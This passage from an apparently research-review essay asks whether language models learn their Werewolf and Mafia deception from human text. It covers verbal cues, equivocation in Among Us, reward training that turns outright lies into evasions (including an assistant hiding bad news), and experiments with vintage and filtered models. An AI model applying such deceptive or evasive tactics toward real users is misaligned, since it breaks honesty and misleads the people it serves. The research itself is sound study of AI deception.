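### Verbal signs of a Werewolf

Cui and colleagues compared the words models used as Werewolves with those they used as Villagers. They controlled for the length of each speech and for which model was speaking, because a model with an unusual style might happen to be a Werewolf more often.

Werewolves still used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, referred more often to themselves and to others, and used fewer aggressive words. These differences are tiny. For example, Werewolves used roughly one extra certainty word in every 1,350 words.

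Werewolves seemed to use more emotional language almost entirely because of one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". When Cui and colleagues removed it from their list of emotional words, the difference fell from 0.139 per 100 words to 0.002. Three people who rated 392 speeches did find the Werewolves slightly more emotional, but they saw a larger difference, 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3, in how much the Werewolves over-explained themselves.

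These results can be compared with two collections of human games in English, though the language, word lists, rules and formats all differ.

| Sign | Werewolves played by models | Human mafiosi |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about others | More | More third-person pronouns on Mafiascum |
| Uncertainty | More | No clear difference on Mafiascum; less confusion in five games by paid recruits |
| Aggression or anger | Less | No clear difference on Mafiascum |
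| Talking about oneself | More | No clear difference on Mafiascum |

The Mafiascum results come from de Ruiter and Kachergis, and the count of confused remarks comes from Ibraheem and colleagues. The lies of models and people match only in talking about others. This is weak evidence that models copy people, because talking about others clearly helps players direct attention away from themselves.

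Human players don't all follow one pattern that a model could copy. In a study of 1,192 Chinese chat games that de Ruiter and Kachergis summarize, the deceivers wrote fewer words than the other players. Among the paid recruits, mafiosi sent about nine messages each and bystanders about four, though the mafiosi's total may include their private chat at night. On Mafiascum, mafiosi wrote longer posts but posted less often, and their total word count didn't clearly differ from that of other players.

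The signs of guilt in models' speeches seem to vary a lot between models. Cui and colleagues trained classifiers on the speeches of individual models and report an accuracy of 53% on speeches by other models. If the models had all learned the same human signs of guilt, the classifiers should have worked fairly well on those speeches too. Accuracy was 96% on the speeches each classifier was trained on, but that figure overstates how well it would do on new speeches by the same model.

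The prompt can also create such signs. Cui and colleagues had six models write speeches for the same 200 moments, first as a Villager speaking normally and then as a Werewolf told to speak like a Villager. The Werewolf speeches contained more words of certainty. Since the role and the instruction changed together, the increase could come from concealing the role or from overdoing the imitation of a Villager.

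### Vague answers and outright lies

In some games, models mislead mostly by being vague. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2 in every seat. Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, such as an impostor saying that it was near a room earlier but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% were omissions. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

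This equivocation is quite unlike the lie of an accused Werewolf who claims to be the Seer. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but still allows them to be vague. That is plausible, but they tested only one model and didn't compare it with a version that lacked the training. The game also has no Seer to impersonate. Equivocation was the most common label for crewmates too, although they had much less to hide, so the model may be vague in general, or the classifier may apply the label too often.

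Equivocation was more common in games where the players ejected more people, with a correlation of about 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. The amount of equivocation did not predict who won.

Human mafiosi can be vague too, like the paid recruits who said it was too early to judge anyone. To learn whether a rate of 91% is unusual, an experimenter would need people to play the same text version of *Among Us*, with the same classifier labeling their statements.

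### How to make the comparison fair

Nobody appears to have compared the lies of people and models while measuring arbitrary habits separately from useful moves. An experimenter could do this by giving people and models the same unfinished games of Werewolf, with the same rules, instructions and word limit, and asking them to write the next speech.

The people should include experienced players and newcomers who have only read the rules. A move that is common among experienced players and rare among newcomers may come from custom or from skill. Each participant should write some speeches as an honest player, so that the experimenter can distinguish how they lie from how they write in general.

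Before collecting speeches, the experimenter would write one list of useful moves and another of arbitrary habits. To check that a habit brings no advantage, they could add it to half of a set of identical speeches and see whether listeners vote differently. The list of habits should record where and when each was common. Veteran players told de Ruiter and Kachergis that early play on Mafiascum resembled a structured debate, while later players increasingly posted their thoughts as they came. The prompt must not suggest anything on either list. Kao and colleagues, for example, asked their agents whom to "lynch", so an agent's use of that word would not be evidence that the word came from a forum.

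A good test would use the "fortune teller theory" in the older Board Game Arena guide, which casts suspicion on the player to the right of a dead Seer. Suppose the Werewolves have killed Ana, everyone knows she was the Seer, and Goran has to accuse Boris, Chloe, Dev or Emil. The experimenter randomly seats one of these four on Ana's right, and separately chooses one whom the others already suspect. If Goran ignores the seating, he will accuse the player on Ana's right 25% of the time.

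The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Who writes Goran's speech | Accuses the player others suspect | Accuses the player on Ana's right |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 55% | 25% |
| Experienced players | 70% | 40% |
| Model A | 70% | 25% |
| Model B | 70% | 40% |

Model A matches the experienced players only on the useful move, as we would expect if it used general strategy or reasoned about beliefs. Model B also shares their habit about seating, which is hard to explain without exposure to the theory. We would need about 150 independent speeches from each group to detect a difference between 25% and 40%.

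The experimenter should also count accusations against the player on Ana's left. If Model B accuses both neighbors unusually often, it may just be picking names that appear near Ana's in the prompt. The experimenter should then ask separate copies of Model B to predict how the villagers would react to each accusation. If the copies predict that the villagers would believe the fortune teller theory, accusing the player on Ana's right could be a strategic choice even though the theory is wrong.

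## Training with and without human games

In one experiment, Shkolnikov told a model only that it was an automated trading system, without giving it a goal or a reason to hide anything. Any deception could still have come from pretraining. Casey and colleagues suggest that models learn how deception works from human text and that later reward training may encourage it. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's training, so it can't show where the strategy came from.

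Changing the training text is the strongest test because it changes the suspected cause. Suppose two models are trained identically, except that only one model's training text includes Mafia threads and guides. If that model makes a false Seer claim in 60% of its replies and the other in 5%, the game text caused most of the first model's false claims. If both make one in 60% of their replies, the game text wasn't needed to produce them. Nobody appears to have made this exact comparison, but researchers have trained game-playing programs with anywhere from thousands of human games to none.

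### Learning from recorded games

For *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), Wu, Zhu and colleagues recorded about 18,800 nine-player games on an online platform, with about 6,000 hours of speech. Their agent has three parts. The Listener, a language model, turns each speech into a list of claims about the players. The Thinker, a separate program, chooses votes, night actions and an outline of the next speech, such as "claim to be the Seer and call Player 9 innocent". The Presenter, another language model, turns the outline into a speech. The Thinker therefore decides whether to lie, and the Presenter mostly supplies the wording.

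The Thinker learned partly by behavior cloning and partly by playing against current and earlier versions of itself. Its training objective combines matching human moves, winning games and guessing the other players' roles.

Wu and colleagues built the Thinker because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played badly on their own. They report that these models failed to grasp common tactics, such as a Werewolf posing as the Seer, but could write a convincing speech once told to use the tactic. They blame a lack of training on Werewolf text. If the models did fail to use the best-known lie in the game, then general web text hadn't taught them to use it reliably. But Wu and colleagues didn't check what was in the models' training data, and a model may be able to describe a tactic without using it in play.

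With the Thinker, GPT-4 won 80% of its games as a Werewolf in a mixed group of models, up from 72%. Human evaluators judged 96% of its Werewolf speeches free of obvious errors, such as revealing its role, up from 67%. These gains could come from the human games, from the reward for winning or from having a separate program plan the speech. Training a second Thinker without human games would help separate these causes.

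The effect of human data on wording is a little clearer. Given the same Thinker, GPT-3.5 produced error-free Werewolf speeches only 29% of the time, while a much smaller model trained on 260,000 human speeches did so 96% of the time. The smaller model may have learned from those speeches how Werewolves keep their role secret, but its training also gave it practice in following outlines, which GPT-3.5 often failed to do.

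In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called MaKTO to copy human reasoning as well as human moves. They collected 331 games from 17 expert players, who wrote down the reasons for their decisions. The training text also explained jargon, such as "Goldwater" for a player the Seer has cleared, and included tips on how a Werewolf can pose as the Seer.

When a model with this training falsely claims to be the Seer, we know that its training text included examples of that lie. An experimenter could therefore use the cloned model to check whether the other tests can detect imitation. For example, under the scoring rule where Goran loses points if Ana is voted out, a model that had learned a script should keep making the claim more often than it did before cloning. If the test found no difference, either the cloning had taught the model something more flexible than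 a script or the test was too weak to detect the script.

Ye and colleagues measured how cloning affects a model's ability to judge other players. In 51 games kept out of training, the original 72-billion-parameter model assigned players to the right side 64% of the time. After cloning, it did so 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the human experts. Its votes against Werewolves improved less, from 67% to 71% correct. These scores show that a few hundred well-annotated games can change a model's play considerably, but they don't measure lying.

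Ye and colleagues report that training a model only on human examples, or only against copies of itself, could make it rigid. It played well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did or when more than three did. We would expect this if the model had learned a script from games in which two players usually claim the role.

In the second stage of training, the cloned model played alongside various other models. The researchers labeled individual decisions as good or bad and trained the model on those labels. A speech usually counted as bad if the other players then voted the speaker out, so the training partly rewarded speeches for their effect on listeners. Other labels came from human ideas about good play, such as the rule that Werewolves should target villagers with special roles.

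This stage raised the average win rate in head-to-head games from 55% to 61%. With a smaller model, Ye and colleagues also tried taking the labels from the recorded human games, without new play. That version won 37% of its games, compared with 53% for the version that learned from live play and 50% for the model trained by cloning alone. The model seems to have needed practice against listeners who responded to its speeches.

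Ye and colleagues also say MaKTO adapts to a new role, the Hunter. The evidence for this is weak, because 134 of the 331 games used for cloning included a Hunter.

Meta's researchers built Cicero in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, and it learned to negotiate from messages that people had written in online games. According to Xu, Yu and colleagues, a learned policy chooses its moves and a language model writes messages to fit them. Its language thus came from the human messages, but planning determined what it was trying to achieve. Cicero is a poor guide to Werewolf, however, because its messages follow from its intended moves, and a Werewolf player often has to say something that conflicts with their plans.

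Wu and colleagues tried a Cicero-like design in Werewolf, in which the planner gave GPT-4 only an intended action, such as a vote. It won 34% of its games, compared with 54% for their own agent. They didn't train GPT-4 on human speeches, so this wasn't a full test of Cicero's method. The result still suggests that a Werewolf's speech needs a more detailed plan than whom to vote for.

### Rewarding models that have already read the web

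Xu and colleagues trained their agent without recorded human games or human opponents. A language model suggests several different things to say or do, and a small separate policy chooses among them. The policy learned from wins and losses against its own earlier versions and against language models with play styles the researchers had written.

As a Werewolf, the agent won 70% of its games when the learned policy chose among the language model's varied suggestions, and 61% when the language model chose among them itself. The improvement therefore came from learning which suggestion to use. When the agent played as a Werewolf with six human players, it won 67% of the time, about the same as a human in that seat (66%) and more often than a plain language model (54%).

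The policy chooses among suggestions by their payoff, but the suggestions come from a language model trained on human text. If Goran's language model suggests a false Seer claim, an attack on Dev and a plea of innocence, the policy can learn which of these tends to win in certain situations without estimating what Chloe believes, but it can't choose a claim that the language model never suggests.

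In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (November 2026), Keyu He and colleagues trained the language model itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, Undercover and Insider.

In the first stage, the model imitated turns from 292 winning games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, with no human players. In the second stage, it controlled one player, with copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates and Gemma-3-27B as the opposing side. The researchers replayed each starting position eight times and trained the model to favor moves from the more successful attempts. The reward came from the result of the game, apart from a penalty for replies the software couldn't read. The training also kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

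They then tested the model on those three games and on three others that it hadn't trained on: Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon.

| Training | Wins in trained games | Wins in unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 39% |
| Imitating stronger models | 57% | 40% |
| Reward, main run at 180 steps | 81% | 54% |
| Reward, main run at 240 steps | 86% | 45% |
| Reward, repeat of the main run at 180 steps | 81% | 38% |
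| Reward, average of ten lighter runs | 75% | 46% |

Imitation greatly improved play in the trained games but barely helped in the others. Reward training sometimes helped in both, but the 54% comes from the best point in the main run. In a repeat of that run, the win rate in unseen games reached 51% after 60 steps and then fell to 38%, slightly below the untrained model's. The ten lighter runs all finished above the imitation-trained model, so the benefit is probably real, but it is smaller and less reliable than it appears from the main run.

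The model's skill at lying carried over to a new opponent less well than its skill at catching liars. Across all six games, reward training raised the hidden side's win rate against Gemma from 52% to 74%, but the rate stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced. The majority side improved against both opponents. Keyu He and colleagues suggest that the deception had adapted to the training opponent. If so, it was more a response to Gemma's behavior than a general ability to work out what listeners believe.

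Reward training also changed the kind of deception. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 22% of their speeches after imitation and 34% after 180 steps of reward training. Statements of fact that they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. The researchers point out that the game record can refute a false statement of fact more easily than an accusation. A similar change appeared in a test outside the games, where an assistant had an incentive to hide bad news. The share of conversations with outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% after 240 steps of reward training, while the share with partial lies, such as evasions, rose from 27% to 45%.

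Reward training also produced word-for-word copying. The researchers counted a speech as a near-copy if its word overlap with an earlier speech was at least 60%. Near-copies rose from 19% of speeches after imitation training to 43% after 180 steps of reward training. In the Werewolf game where the villagers repeated their Seer's speech, Shirley repeated the Seer's statement that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted, referring to herself by name.

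Shirley copied her scripted-sounding speech from the Seer in the same game, and the habit grew because it helped the model win. Copying makes it easy to agree on a vote. It may also have helped these villagers recognize each other, since the same model played all of them, but this wouldn't work among strangers. So formulaic speech can come from reward training as well as from human games.

Other researchers reward a speech for its effect on listeners. Keyu He and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Sarkar and colleagues that rewards messages for influencing other players in a game based on *Among Us*, and a 2026 method by Zheng and colleagues that rewards persuasive impact. These rewards are closer to the definition of strategic deception than a reward for winning, because winning also depends on how everyone else plays. Keyu He and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues,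 who found that rewarding only wins didn't reliably teach models to play hidden-role games.

But all of these language models were trained on large amounts of web text before reward training. Qwen3-4B's text may have included guides to Werewolf, and the three "unseen" games were unseen only during reward training. Resistance is closely related to Avalon, and people have written about both online. Reward training may have taught the model new lies or made it more likely to use lies it had already learned from web text.

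### Bluffing from payoffs alone

Programs can learn to bluff without human examples. Suppose Chloe and Dev each put one coin in a pot. Chloe draws a card that only she sees, and it is equally likely to be a winning or a losing card. She can show the card, which settles who takes the pot, or bet one more coin. If she bets, Dev can give up the pot or match the bet and see the card.

Chloe should always bet with the winning card. With the losing card, a bet is a bluff, and her best strategy is to bluff some of the time:

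- If she never bluffs, Dev can safely give up whenever she bets. She wins one coin half the time and loses one coin half the time, for an average of zero.
- If she always bluffs, Dev can match every bet. She wins two coins half the time and loses two half the time, which is also an average of zero.
- If she bluffs with one losing card in three, she gains an average of 1/3 of a coin per game, whether Dev gives up or matches the bet.

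A program can find this strategy by self-play, meaning that it plays both Chloe and Dev. It starts with random moves. After each game, it works out how much better each player would have done with a different move, and it becomes more likely to choose the moves that would have done better. If Dev gives up too often, Chloe bluffs more because bluffing is more profitable. Dev then gains by matching more bets, which makes bluffing less profitable. Averaged over many games, the program's bluffing rate approaches one in three.

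This method is called counterfactual regret minimization. Libratus, a poker program that Brown and Sandholm described in 2018, used a version of it to beat top professionals. Such programs need the rules and payoffs of poker but no record of how people bluff.

In 2019, Serrino and colleagues applied the method to a hidden-role game in a system called DeepRole. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepRole plays five-player Avalon without conversation, and combines regret minimization with neural networks that estimate the value of a position. Without conversation, a player with a hidden role can mislead others only through moves, for instance by helping a mission succeed to look loyal.

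Poker and Avalon without speech show that payoffs alone can be enough to produce deceptive play, but not that a language model's lies arise this way. In poker, a bluff misleads an opponent because the bettor would also bet with a good card. A false claim of "I'm the Seer" also depends on the meaning of English words, which a language model learns from text full of people persuading and deceiving one another.

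An intermediate case would be a program that learned seven-player Werewolf entirely by self-play but chose what to say from a short menu, with statements such as "I am the Seer", "Player 3 is a Werewolf" and "I have no information". If it learned to claim to be the Seer when playing as a Werewolf, the payoffs would be enough to produce that lie once people had supplied the words. Xu and colleagues built an agent with a menu of 13 actions, including claiming to be the Seer. But a language model turned the chosen action into speech, so the agent as a whole still depended on human text.

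### A language model from 1930

A language model needs human text to learn English, but that text doesn't have to include games of Mafia. One way to exclude them is to train only on text from before the game existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model, one trained only on text from before a chosen date. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Davidoff invented Mafia more than 50 years after that cutoff.

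The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's download page, explains that the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training, and offers it for controlled comparisons. Nobody appears to have tested either model on Mafia or Werewolf. Such a test could work like this:

1. Use the base models, which have had pretraining but no training as assistants.
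2. Put the complete rules in the prompt, in plain English that would have made sense in 1930. The rules should say that players may make false statements.
3. Add a few short examples that show the format of a game. None should contain a false role claim, because either model might copy it.
4. Present the position where Chloe has the deciding vote, in the three versions where nobody, Boris or Chloe has seen Ana's card.
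5. Compare how probable each model finds two prepared replies, a false claim to be the Seer and an ordinary defense.

Choosing among prepared replies would suit talkie better than writing speeches. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests about the past, reports that talkie's base model did best when scoring was based on the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers. On fill-in-the-blank questions, which were scored separately, it got 1.5, compared with 85.8 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

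Probabilities can also mislead. *Chronologic* found that modern models sometimes did worse than chance because they gave a modern-sounding answer a higher probability than an authentic old one. In the Werewolf test, the twin might similarly give a higher probability to whichever reply sounds more like a web page. The experimenter should therefore keep the replies the same, change only what Chloe knows, and measure how the probabilities change.

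Suppose talkie assigns the false claim six times the probability of the ordinary defense when nobody has seen the card, and twice the probability when Chloe has. Suppose the twin's ratios are 30 and 10. The twin's stronger preference for the claim could come from training on text about Mafia or from a difference in style. But in both models, the preference falls to a third when Chloe has seen the card. The table shows how to interpret this result and two others, assuming that telling the models about Boris changes nothing.

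| Talkie: nobody has seen the card, Chloe has | Twin: nobody has seen the card, Chloe has | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 30, 10 | A model can take Chloe's knowledge into account without having read about Mafia |
| 6, 6 | 30, 10 | Modern text helps, either by teaching the game or by making the model more capable |
| 6, 6 | 30, 30 | Neither model takes Chloe's knowledge into account |

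### What could go wrong with the comparison

Talkie may be too weak to follow the game. Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to write programs in Python, a modern programming language, from a few examples in the prompt. The models did far worse than modern ones. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie replaced a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Keeping track of seven players, their roles and their votes is probably much harder.

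If talkie can't answer basic questions about the rules, we couldn't conclude anything about imitation from its failure to lie well. A sensible lie would still be a clear positive result, because exposure to the game could hardly explain it in a model that had never read about Mafia.

The two models also differ in more than their exposure to Mafia. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on average, even after excluding questions that a reader in 1930 couldn't have answered. talkie-lm warns that the two sets of training text differ significantly in subject matter as well as date. Old text also contains scanning errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on pages read by conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

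Some later text leaked into the training data. Talkie can give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These events came decades before Mafia, but a misdated document or a modern editor's introduction could have been written after the game was invented. The experimenter should test talkie on Mafia jargon and, if possible, search its training text for mentions of the game. Replacing the role names with new ones would also reduce the influence of any leaked text.

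A result would be more convincing if a second vintage model shared it, though an earlier cutoff wouldn't necessarily prevent leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The paper also reports that talkie's base model predicts text from before its cutoff better than later text (1.14 versus 1.61 bits per byte, where lower is better). A prompt in present-day English could therefore put talkie at a disadvantage before the game begins.

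The conversational version of talkie is less suitable because modern models helped to train it. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback gives talkie some modern habits, and an earlier version spoke in lists after the training. If the conversational version bluffed well, it might have learned some of the skill from Claude.

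A model would learn a great deal about deceit even from perfectly filtered text from before 1931. Such text includes poker manuals, detective stories, reports of fraud trials and plays such as *Othello*, in which Iago plants false beliefs in one listener after another. If talkie made a sensible false claim, it could not be imitating Mafia players, but it might still be applying a general strategy from these older sources.

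A stronger vintage model would remove the most serious obstacle. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at about the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. Models of about that level played complete games of Werewolf in 2023 experiments by Xu, Wang and colleagues, though not very well.

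### Removing the game from a modern corpus

Developers could instead train a modern model on text with all writing about Mafia removed. The remaining text would cover the same history and styles of writing as an ordinary model's, and the model could be much more capable than talkie. Comparing it with an ordinary model would isolate the effect of game text better than comparing models whose training texts are nearly a century apart. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, but research on other subjects suggests that such filtering can work.

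Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model's medical ability. Token filtering still worked when some tokens were misclassified as medical or non-medical, provided that the models had enough training.

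A filter for Mafia would be harder to define than one for medicine. It would have to catch forum threads, guides, video transcripts, novels, research papers and discussions in other languages, as well as descriptions of the tactics that never name the game. An exact search for "Mafia" would miss many of these and remove a lot of writing about organized crime.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that filtering training data can change a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. The researchers trained models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about AI, which they filtered out using a list of blocked terms. The filtered models chose misaligned behavior less often. Adding text about AI systems behaving well had a much larger effect, cutting the misalignment rate on one set of questions from 40% to 6%. Text about Werewolves could similarly affect how a model plays a Werewolf. The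 study is only a rough guide, though, because the researchers didn't filter game text, and a model can answer questions about safe behavior without having read about AI.

An experiment on Werewolf could train four kinds of model:

- one on the complete corpus
- one without writing about Mafia, Werewolf and close relatives such as Town of Salem
- one without an equal amount of randomly chosen forum discussion
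- one with extra Mafia threads

The random removal would test whether losing forum discussion of any kind makes a model worse at arguing. The extra threads would show whether more exposure leads to more false claims. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the added text made up about 1% of the training tokens. One percent of 550 billion tokens is 5.5 billion, so the Mafiascum dataset, at roughly 50 million tokens, would have to be repeated about 110 times to reach that share. A smaller share would be more realistic and reduce the risk that the model memorized the threads.

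The researchers should train several models of each kind, because training runs can differ by chance. Even when Keyu He and colleagues started ten runs from the same model, the final win rates in unseen games ranged from 41% to 51%.

Suppose the models trained on the complete corpus make the false Seer claim in 60% of replies, those trained without random forum discussion in 59%, and those trained without Mafia text in 45%. Reading about the game would account for about 14 percentage points. The remaining 45% could come from reasoning about listeners or from strategies learned elsewhere. The experimenter could give the filtered models the test in which only Chloe's knowledge changes, and could also widen the filter. If false claims fell to 30% after also removing text about Avalon and *Among Us*, and to 15% after also removing poker and detective fiction, that would suggest the models had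 learned strategies from other kinds of writing. Each wider filter would need its own random control, because removing so much text could also make a model worse at understanding people.
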